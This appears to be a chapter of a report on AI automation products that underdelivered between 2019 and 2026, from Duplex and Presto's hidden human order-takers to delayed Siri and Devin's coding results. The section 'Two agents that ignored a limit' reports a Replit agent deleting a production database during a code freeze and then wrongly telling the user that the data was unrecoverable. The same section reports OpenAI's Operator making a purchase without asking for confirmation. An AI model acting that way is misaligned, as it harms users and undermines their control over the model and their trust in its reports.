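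Duplex's software still failed fairly often. In May 2019, when Duplex worked in almost every American state, Google told the New York Times for its article *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* that people started about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of the calls that the software started. A person therefore took part in about 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15).

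The newspaper's own test went worse. Its reporters tried to make more than a dozen bookings, according to Android Police (2019). Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) notes that only four succeeded, and that people completed three of those. A dozen or so attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. In one call, Duplex didn't pick up the cues that a table was available. The demonstration had been so convincing that a real person could pass for the software. One caller with an Irish accent laughed when asked whether he was a robot, and said he wasn't. The man who took the call found him "perfectly human", and Google later confirmed that the caller was a person in a call centre.

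Firstpost (2019) notes that Google had been open about people taking over when the Assistant fumbled a question during the first rollout. But these takeovers account for only about 11 of the 36 percentage points. A person was on the line from the start for the other 25.

In 2022, Google closed a related product that filled in forms on websites. It kept the phone calls and later used them for other narrow tasks, such as asking shops about prices.

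### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Software for a shop without tills has to get a whole list of items right, while a phone call to a restaurant only has to get a table. Amazon introduced Just Walk Out, its system for such shops, in 2016. The customer checks in at the entrance with a bank card, an app or a palm reader. *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* describes how cameras and sensors detect each item that leaves a shelf. The software has to work out who took the item and whether they put it back. When the customer leaves, Amazon charges for whatever is on the list.

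In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States and replacing it with smart trolleys that show a running total, as Shibu reported in Entrepreneur. Tony Hoggett, an Amazon executive, said people doing a large grocery shop wanted to know what they were spending, but Just Walk Out showed them the total only in an emailed receipt.

The Information, a technology news site, had found another possible reason. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* summarises its report that more than 1,000 remote workers labelled video to train the system and reviewed cases where it had failed. In mid-2022 Just Walk Out needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales. Amazon's target was 20 to 50, so the system needed at least 14 times as many reviews as planned.

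Amazon called the coverage "erroneous". In the post quoted by Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, it said that most AI systems improve because people annotate examples for them, including real shopping data. This is a good answer to the popular claim that workers in India were simply cashiers watching from a distance, but it answers the figure of 700 less well. The published figure doesn't separate labelling a video later to train the next model, which has no effect on the customer's bill, from deciding whether a man took one yoghurt or two, which is part of the checkout. Only Amazon could divide it up. The target does suggest that the company saw most of the reviews as a problem to eliminate.

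The size of the basket probably mattered too, because each item is another thing the system can fail to track. Suppose the 700 reviews came from baskets of 20 items, and each item had the same independent chance of needing a check. About 6% of items would then need one. With the same software, a basket of three items would need a review only 17% of the time. To get 20-item baskets down to 50 reviews per 1,000, Amazon would have to cut the rate per item to about 0.26%, less than a twentieth of the earlier rate.

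By that reasoning, the system suits small shops much better than supermarkets. When Amazon removed the system from its Fresh stores, the company had already licensed it to other retailers, including Hudson Markets, which sells to travellers, and planned to install it in more of their shops that year.

### McDonald's, IBM and Presto

Drive-through customers are in a hurry, with their engines running, and often want something changed, though taking their orders looks about as narrow a task as booking a table. From 2021, IBM's software took orders at more than 100 McDonald's restaurants. In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would shut the system off by 26 July, according to The Washington Times (2024). In ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, IBM describes its technology as "fast and accurate", while McDonald's declines to comment on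 its accuracy. Their statements don't make clear whether mistakes, cost or something else ended the trial.

Far more is known about Presto Automation, a Californian company that sold voice ordering to fast-food chains, because it was investigated by the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the SEC's findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

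Until September 2022, every Presto unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings called it "our technology". Presto then began to install its own version, which turned the customer's speech into text. For every order, an agent in a place such as the Philippines or India had to read the text and enter the order, and the software then turned a confirmation into speech for the customer. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking".

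Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Investors could easily mistake this for the share of orders that the software completed alone, when a system could score 100% without ever completing an order on its own. Several executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

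Presto corrected these claims in stages after learning of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders, and in November it said that over 70% of orders needed them. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) reported that figure in early December. A week later Presto explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing a newer version. At most of the others, agents handled 100% of orders. The average non-intervention rate, which is the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff, had also fallen to 85%, even though remote agents were working on nearly all orders.

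### When human help costs more than it saves

It may seem odd that anyone would sell an automatic order-taker that couldn't take an order. The arithmetic shows why it could still make money. Let L be the cost of having an employee take an order, s the cost of the system per order, h the share of orders that need a person, and c the cost of that person's help each time. The saving per order is

L − s − hc

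and it reaches zero when

h = (L − s)/c

If people have to help with a larger share than this, the product costs more than it saves.

Suppose an employee costs $15 an hour and takes 30 orders in that time, so L is 50 cents, and the system costs 15 cents per order. When a restaurant employee has to drop other work to rescue an order, the help might cost 60 cents, which is more than L because the customer has to repeat things. Help from an agent in a low-wage country might cost 20 cents. These prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

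| Share of orders that need a person | Saving per order if restaurant staff help | Saving per order if agents abroad help |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 cents | 34 cents |
| 22% | 22 cents | 31 cents |
| 70% | −7 cents | 21 cents |
| 100% | −25 cents | 15 cents |

With restaurant staff, the product stops saving money when people handle 58% of orders. With agents abroad, the formula puts that threshold at 175%, so the product saves money even if a person handles every order. In that case, all of the saving comes from lower wages, and the software's main contribution is to let somebody thousands of miles away do the job.

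If the restaurant pays a fixed fee and the supplier employs the agents, the restaurant saves the same amount whatever h is, and the supplier bears the cost of the agents. A chain could therefore be content with a product that needs people for 70% of orders, while the supplier's shareholders, who expect profits to grow as the software takes over, have good reason to be alarmed.

The formula also treats c as fixed, but it usually depends on how the help is organised. In this example, an employee who only waits for the software to fail costs 50 cents per order, even if it never fails, which is more than the 35 cents the system would otherwise save. The restaurant saves money only if that employee can make food between failures. Remote agents can spread their waiting time across many restaurants, but most restaurants are busy at lunchtime, so the supplier needs enough agents for the peak.

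### Training the system or hiding its faults

One can defend this reliance on people as a normal way to build software that learns, and customers have little reason to care who enters an order if it is right. Retail Insight Network argues that human labelling is the only way to verify a model's accuracy, and that companies routinely send this work to India because of its large, cheap workforce. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, and software engineers review code that AI has written. After its agents' role became public, Presto similarly said that they helped to train the system and that it should need them less over time, Central Maine reports. It also began to promote "humans in the loop" as an advantage that left restaurant staff free to prepare food.

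The less friendly interpretation is that hidden workers let a company sell an unfinished product as finished. Presto was making misleading statements about its technology when it received about $49.8 million from investors on going public in September 2022, and when it raised another $9.5 million the following May. The SEC objected only to what Presto had told investors about the workers, not to its use of them. It ordered Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier.

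If the people are mainly there to train the system, it should need them less over time. Presto's newer version needed fewer people than the original, but its agents were still entering about 70% of orders six months after the pilot began. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Lefevre, a later chief executive, blames the agents for stepping in too often, which he says made the software look worse than it was and kept it from learning to handle unusual orders.

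He may be partly right. An agent whose job is to prevent mistakes will step in whenever in doubt, so the 70% reflects the agents' caution as well as the software's weakness. But this doesn't excuse the original version, which couldn't process an order alone. An agent's correction is also a useful training example, probably a better one than a wrong order that nobody corrects.

Duplex fits the ordinary explanation best, since Google had said that people would take over some calls and its caller told the truth when asked. Presto's filings fit the other explanation. Just Walk Out is harder to place. Amazon planned to reduce the reviews but was still far from its target by mid-2022, and Retail Insight Network concludes that labelling had become too labour-intensive for the improvement it brought.

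### Drive-through ordering in 2025 and 2026

Some chains now openly use employees as a backstop for automated ordering. At Bojangles, a chicken chain whose ordering system runs on Hi Auto's software, employees listen to every order through their headsets and can take over at any point. The first live test showed the need for this when a customer asked for a breakfast sandwich with the biscuit hollowed out. A human cashier would have typed that in, but the software had no entry for it. Restaurant Business reports that Bojangles collected about 300 new entries during the pilot and posts an extra employee in each new market to catch odd requests.

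The company says about 3% of orders go to an employee. Like Presto's old rate, this figure counts only orders passed to restaurant staff. According to the SEC's order, Presto's executives in 2021 understood Hi Auto's system to have some support from human agents too, though this may no longer be true.

Independent tests give a better idea of how well these systems work. Intouch Insight, which sends people to restaurants posing as customers, has tested them three times, in *Emerging Experiences* (2025), *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). Each test had 120 visits to three chains. For comparison, the last column gives the average accuracy in Intouch's main drive-through survey, using the 2024 survey for January 2025.

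| Test | AI took the whole order | Orders correct | Orders correct in main survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| Summer 2025 | 72% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Summer 2026 | 64% | 90.8% | 89.3% |

In 2026, the AI completed 77 of the 92 orders it worked on, or 84%, compared with about 77% the previous summer. It seems to have completed fewer orders overall, but it took no part in 28 of the visits, perhaps because staff had switched it off.

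Accuracy improved more. The 90.8% is 109 correct orders out of 120, so it appears to include the 28 that people took. Even if people got all 28 right, 81 of the other 92 (88%) were correct. With samples this small, some of the improvement could be chance. Nearly three in ten customers still had to repeat part of their order.

A low rate of human help can also be a bad sign, because software that doesn't detect its own mistakes will seldom hand an order to an employee. In summer 2025, orders were correct 81% of the time when the AI did everything and 95% of the time when it handed over to an employee. The January results by chain show a similar pattern. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* praises Bojangles because staff stepped in on only 3% of orders there, against 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. But only 78% of the Bojangles orders were correct, the worst result of the three,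 while Taco Bell's 93% was the best. The sample was only 40 visits to each chain, however, and the menus differ.

Such mistakes reduce the savings. If a wrong order costs $3 in food and time, the six extra mistakes per 100 orders in January 2025 would cost 18 cents per order, about half of the 35 cents the system could save in the earlier example. By 2026 this cost had almost disappeared. The AI also offered customers extra items more often than employees did, which brings in some money.

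The chains have expanded their use of voice ordering accordingly. Taco Bell had it at more than 890 restaurants by July 2026, according to Revell's *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026). In October, QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) reported that Bojangles used AI ordering at nearly 500 locations, with a "success rate" of 98%. That is close to the share of orders the software handles without staff, so it probably measures whether the software completed the order, not whether the customer got the right food. Checkers and Rally's, whose AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, has halved the share that needs staff since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

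McDonald's is also trying again. After leaving IBM, it turned to Google for AI systems (Fortune, 2026), and it plans to install a system called ArchIQ in its American restaurants from 2027. ArchIQ takes orders, tracks stock and weighs each bag before it leaves the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The scales could catch a missing burger, whether the software or a cook left it out, but probably not a missing slice of cheese.

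Most restaurants haven't followed. In a 2026 industry report cited by the trade site Restaurant Dive, only 6% used AI for customer orders. Chick-fil-A has ruled it out for its drive-throughs, and better software may not change that. Betz (2026), in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, reports that the chain's chief executive considers human contact central to its hospitality.

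## Assistants and agents pulled back between 2024 and 2026

Apple released its new Siri more than a year late because it wasn't reliable enough. The assistant searches people's private messages, so Apple couldn't have employees monitor it and take over when it got stuck, as a restaurant can with drive-through orders. OpenAI had different reasons for no longer letting people pay for goods inside ChatGPT. Few merchants had joined, and few customers had bought anything. Other companies partly reversed plans to replace staff, or changed an agent after it did something its user hadn't approved.

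### What Apple promised in June 2024

Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones and computers, had long been able to set a timer or send a text. In June 2024, Apple (2024) announced a version that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's messages and emails, and carry out hundreds of actions in other apps. In one example, the user asks "When is Mom's flight landing?", and Siri finds the flight details and checks them against live flight tracking.

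To answer that question, Siri has to work out who Mom is, find the right message among thousands, ignore last year's trip, read the flight number and look it up. If each of these five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, Siri would answer correctly 77% of the time.

Apple said that some features would arrive "over the course of the next year". The announcement mostly used the future tense for the new abilities, but Apple wrote in a picture caption that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps".

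### The delay and the reported success rate

On 7 March 2025 Apple said that the features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). The original schedule ran until about June 2025, and Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) points out that a late spring update would still have been on time. The statement therefore meant that Apple expected to miss even that date.

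A week later Bloomberg reported on a meeting of Apple's Siri division. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a passage in which Robby Walker, a senior director, blamed quality problems and said that the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time". He thought his team could raise those percentages enough for users to rely on the technology. But 9to5Mac reports that he also said it was unclear when the features would launch.

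Someone who made three such requests a day would get about one failure a day if Siri succeeded two-thirds of the time, and one every day or two if it succeeded 80% of the time. At 80%, Siri is worth using unchecked only if a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good. If Siri saves a minute by finding Mom's flight, and a wrong answer means an hour's wait at the airport, it would have to be right more than 98% of the time. The user could check each answer against the original email, but that takes about as long as looking up the flight without Siri.

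Nobody outside Apple knows which requests the testers behind Walker's figure tried, or whether they counted a half-right answer as a success. Walker was also defending a delay to his own staff, so he had little reason to overstate how well the software worked. Still, companies rarely let a figure like this become public, and it agrees with what Apple's executives said later.

### Three accounts of what went wrong

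In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). Apple had planned two designs, V1 and V2. V1 was working before the 2024 announcement, and Apple used it to build the first demonstrations. The company was highly confident of releasing it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers spent months improving its searches and making it work better with more apps, but concluded that V1 would never reach the quality customers expected and that they had to move to V2.

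By this account, the demonstrations showed a real system, but Apple wrongly assumed that a few more months of work would make it reliable.

Apple set a March 2026 deadline for the new design, but in February *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* (Gurman, 2026) reported that testers had found new problems. Siri didn't always process requests properly, took too long over complex ones, and cut off people who spoke quickly. It also sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself. The search of personal data, which the flight example depends on, was the feature most likely to be delayed, and Apple was apparently considering releasing it with a "preview" label. Gurman's sources were anonymous, but Apple did miss the March date.

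Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave a more flattering explanation in 2026. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he says that Apple had a first version working "on top of the original Siri" but rebuilt the assistant from scratch because it felt that version wasn't delivering on the company's vision. That first version seems to be V1. Ambition may well have lengthened the delay, since a team that has to start again might as well aim higher. But Walker's percentages and the 2026 test reports better support Federighi's explanation that the software wasn't good enough to release.

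Gurman suggests that privacy contributed too. Apple trains its models on licensed and artificially generated data rather than data taken directly from its users. Amazon's reviewers could label video of real shoppers whenever the checkout software couldn't interpret it, but Apple had no comparable way to learn from a customer's failed search.

### The advertisements

While engineers worked on V1, Apple used the promised features to sell phones. It took down a 2024 Siri video advertisement after announcing the delay, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025).

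The National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, had also examined Apple's website, which listed features under the words "Available Now". BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) summarises the division's findings that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it, because several of the features were released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and that the footnotes were too hard to notice. During the inquiry, Apple changed its wording about Siri and permanently dropped a video called "More Personal Siri". Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but said it would follow the recommendations.

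In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by iPhone buyers, without admitting wrongdoing. The buyers alleged that Apple had "promoted AI capabilities that did not exist at the time", according to CTV News. Federighi said that V1 was working in 2024, and both claims could be true, because a capability can work in a laboratory for years without being available on the phones customers buy.

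### What Apple released

Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, its latest iPhone software (Holt, 2026, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*). That was 27 months after the first announcement. In June, Apple (2026) had described it as a beta, or unfinished version. Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and from China altogether, citing privacy, security and regulation, so those limits are not evidence of how well Siri works.

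Early users disagree about that. The technology writer David Pogue tested the finished version with 125 requests and called it "a life changer". Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) agrees that it "really works", but notes that several failures came from apps that Siri wasn't properly connected to, such as Health. In a later post, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), Pogue says he has largely stopped opening apps.

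MacLennan (2026), a communications consultant, reported worse results in *Comms With Siri AI & Apple Intelligence*. He completed 33 tests, nearly all of them tasks from his own work, and tried most of them only once. Sixteen worked the first time, eleven partly worked and six failed.

His worst results came from searching his own material, the feature that had caused the longest delay. Only one of six attempts succeeded cleanly. When he asked what a client had last wanted from him, Siri answered from a three-month-old meeting note and missed three emails she had sent that month. It also told him that a document had never arrived, although it had been in his inbox for over a week. Siri proofread well, but when he asked for a LinkedIn post in his usual style, it wrote as though he worked for Apple.

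Siri fully succeeded in 48% of MacLennan's tests and at least partly succeeded in 82%, slightly above the top of the range Walker gave for the unfinished version. These figures don't rule out an improvement, because Apple's testers probably tried different and perhaps easier requests. With only 33 tests, the rate of full success on requests like MacLennan's could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

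Pogue's enthusiasm is also compatible with these results. He had used the beta all summer, so he had time to learn which requests worked. An assistant will seldom fail someone who mostly makes those requests, but MacLennan started from the jobs he needed done.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI's shopping feature lasted a much shorter time. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products within a ChatGPT conversation. Its first partners were Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, and Shopify, whose software runs the online stores of millions of merchants. Walmart soon joined.

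A demonstration of buying inside ChatGPT needs only one product from one shop, but a public service needs current prices and stock levels from every merchant. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that merchants who wanted ChatGPT to recommend their goods had to supply detailed data in a form the model could read. Somebody also has to charge the right tax, which in the United States depends on where the buyer lives and what the product is. OpenAI still had no system for state sales taxes in February 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026). Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*, which relays reporting by The Information, also lists payments, stock and fraud checks as unfinished.

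Very few Shopify merchants sold anything this way. On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that about a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number in ChatGPT was closer to 30 and rising, according to *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. The two counts conflict, but even the higher one is fewer than one in 60,000 Shopify merchants.

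Customers weren't very interested either. According to reporting relayed by Value Added Resource, people asked ChatGPT what to buy, compared the options and collected links, but rarely completed a purchase there. Several people involved told Modern Retail (2026) that the feature hadn't increased sales. Part of the reason may have been that few merchants were connected. Shoppers may also have preferred to pay on a site that already had their address and card. The published accounts don't separate the two explanations.

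In early March OpenAI confirmed that it was moving purchases back to the retailers. In a post later that month, it said that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. This explanation is vague, but it fits Modern Retail's report that merchants had decided to let ChatGPT handle discovery and keep the rest of the transaction themselves. A Walmart executive quoted by Retail Insight Network called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time" and said that Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, would run inside ChatGPT instead. People buying from Shopify merchants now finish their purchases in the merchant's store, which opens in a browser within the app.

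The withdrawal of Instant Checkout is therefore much stronger evidence of problems with integration and demand than of model errors. None of these accounts attributes it to ChatGPT ordering the wrong thing or charging the wrong amount. Even with a more accurate model, Instant Checkout would still have needed a way to collect state sales tax. The episode doesn't show that the model was reliable either, because so few people bought anything that a fairly common mistake might have gone unnoticed.

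### Companies that went back to using people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and came back less often with the same problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human if they wanted one.

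Both statements could be true. An average satisfaction score mostly reflects common questions, such as when a refund will arrive. It can stay high while the software handles disputed payments or stolen identities badly, because few chats are about those. But Siemiatkowski didn't say how large the decline was, or how much of it came from the software's mistakes rather than from having too few people. Klarna kept the assistant and continued to give it more work, retreating only from the idea that customer service needed almost no people.

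In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its count, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union told the national workplace tribunal that calls were in fact rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

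The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week made the cuts look doubtful. Spread over 45 people, that is about nine calls each per working day, so unless a typical call took most of an hour, the bot had saved far less than 45 people's work. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could manage with fewer people. But as far as outsiders can tell, it misjudged how many staff it needed, and the reversal is poor evidence of how often the bot gave wrong answers. Controlled tests of customer-service agents, such as *τ-bench*, are much better evidence of that.

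### Two agents that ignored a limit

Siri's failures mostly wasted time, but an agent with access to a database or a credit card can do more damage. Two incidents in 2025 show how weak some of the safeguards were.

In July the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing and running programs. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the production database, which held the application's live records. Its messages then wrongly said that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

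The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, so it held only as long as the model followed it. The agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, made projects easier to restore, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but can't make them.

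Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes. The agent may misread instructions as often as before, but it can no longer destroy the live records while working on the test copy. Because each failure does less harm, the product doesn't need to succeed as often.

The other incident involved Operator, an agent that OpenAI had released in January 2025 to use websites on people's behalf. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed and said it was improving how Operator asked for confirmation.

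Operator itself had to recognise when an action needed approval. As with Replit's code freeze, the limit depended on the same model whose mistakes it was meant to contain. Training can reduce how often the model fails to ask. A payment system could block any charge the user hasn't approved, even when the model doesn't ask, but the user would then have to approve every purchase.

Siri AI also asks for confirmation before acting, at least sometimes. In MacLennan's tests, it showed him a text message before sending it and checked with him before moving a meeting. A handful of tests can't show whether it fails to ask once in a hundred requests. At that rate, a popular assistant would send many messages without approval.

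### Surveys of failed pilots

Writers often cite surveys to argue that such incidents and reversals are typical. The most famous figure comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News stories reported this as a finding that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a clear effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded by the report's standard.

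A failure rate of 75% would still be high, but it wouldn't measure reliability either, because a tool that worked every time would count as a failure if its effect was too small to see in the accounts or if managers never measured it. People who attend AI conferences also aren't a random sample of managers, and many of the tools were not agents.

In June 2025 the research company Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a forecast, though people often cite it as a count of cancellations. Gartner had also polled more than 3,000 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, but not about how many projects they had abandoned. It didn't publish a method for getting from those answers to 40%, so the figure isn't good evidence of a failure rate.

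Even an accurate count of cancellations would be hard to interpret. A company that tries ten cheap pilots and keeps the best two has cancelled 80% of them, but may consider the effort a success.

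## Coding agents: a gap that narrowed quickly

Coding agents are the clearest exception to this run of retreats, although they began in much the same way. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin as the first AI software engineer, but two early customers published results showing that it failed at most of the tasks they gave it. By September 2026 AI was writing over 90% of new code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and most of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once.

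### Devin's launch

Devin worked in its own computing environment, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Cognition (2024) tweeted that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies.

An agent that made a thousand decisions, getting each one right 99.9% of the time, independently and without correcting itself, would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. The launch post also disclosed that Devin solved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in open-source Python projects, which means it failed about six times out of seven.

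For early 2024 this was still a big advance. The best earlier system had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 problems, for up to 45 minutes each. It then applied each of Devin's changes and ran the project's tests, and 79 passed. Cognition acknowledged that the comparison with earlier systems was not quite like for like, because Devin could explore the project, run code and try again after an error.

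The launch video that drew the most criticism showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Carl Brown, a veteran developer with a YouTube channel, critiqued it in detail in April 2024, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The customer had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing models on an Amazon cloud server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition left out the sentence that asked for instructions and told Devin to figure it out. Devin wrote and debugged code instead, and fixed an error in a file that it had created itself. The work took Devin many hours, while Brown did what the customer had asked for in about 30 minutes.

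Tesla's 2016 film showed the car making the trip that viewers thought they were watching, whereas Devin had been given only part of the job in the Upwork video. An agent that can set up unfamiliar software and repair its own mistakes is useful, but Wu had written that Devin could do "real jobs on Upwork".

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Devin went on general sale in December 2024. Answer.AI, which regularly tries out AI tools for developers, used it for a month and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin did well on its first two tasks, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a planet tracker for a team member who gave all his instructions from his phone. But of the 20 tasks the team gave it in all, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

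A success rate of 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published nine months earlier. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could have been from about 3% to 38%, and the tasks were different from the benchmark's, so the match is partly luck. Still, a buyer who relied on the benchmark rather than the video would have had roughly the right expectations.

The team's bigger complaint was that it couldn't predict which tasks would succeed. All three successes in its table were among the 11 new projects and research questions, not the 9 tasks involving existing code. But this split would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the team was right not to rely on the pattern.

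Failures also wasted time. Devin spent more than a day on a task that a hosting service didn't support, and invented features that the service didn't have. It produced a colour theme that seemed to work until someone tried to change it and found that it did nothing. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. The team went back to tools such as the AI code editor Cursor, in which the developer directs the work in smaller steps.

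A developer at Liquid AI, another AI company, had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. By April 2025, the same developer was paying for Devin with his own money and compared it to having three to five interns, whose work an engineer still had to finish. He evidently found it useful even though it still failed at many routine tasks and needed supervision.

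### When the tests pass and the maintainer says no

SWE-bench scores rose quickly after Devin, but a change that passes the tests isn't necessarily good enough to use. In March 2026 METR published a study measuring this gap. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. All three projects supply problems to SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked, 500-problem version of the benchmark.

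The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR counted any change that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. In a small check, the tests had wrongly failed a good change for only one of 27 problems.

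Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' merge rates by 68%, so an agent whose work was as acceptable as the human changes would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, compared with about 35 points without it. These figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests on average, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the maintainers' verdict instead of the tests cut the estimated time horizon from about 50 minutes to 8.

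Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something else in the program. The failures tended to become less serious with successive Claude models, an improvement that a merge rate doesn't show. METR found only weak evidence that test scores were also improving faster than merge rates, and the difference mostly disappeared when it considered only the best model of each period.

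METR cautioned that the study doesn't establish a limit on what the agents could do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer can revise a change after review and resubmit it. Many of the untidy changes would probably have needed only one more round. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

The study makes an earlier METR result less surprising. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers were slower with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. If about half of the code that passes the tests still needs work, someone with five years' experience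 of a project may well be better off writing the code from scratch.

### Coding agents in late 2026

Many of these results are now out of date. In early January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison thought that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which much harder coding problems became feasible (Willison, 2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) was still reporting gains that November. Devin also improved. A post about its first 18 months, published by the technology services company WWT, says that the rate at which customers merged its changes doubled in a year, though customers may also have learned which tasks to give it.

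In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 (金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

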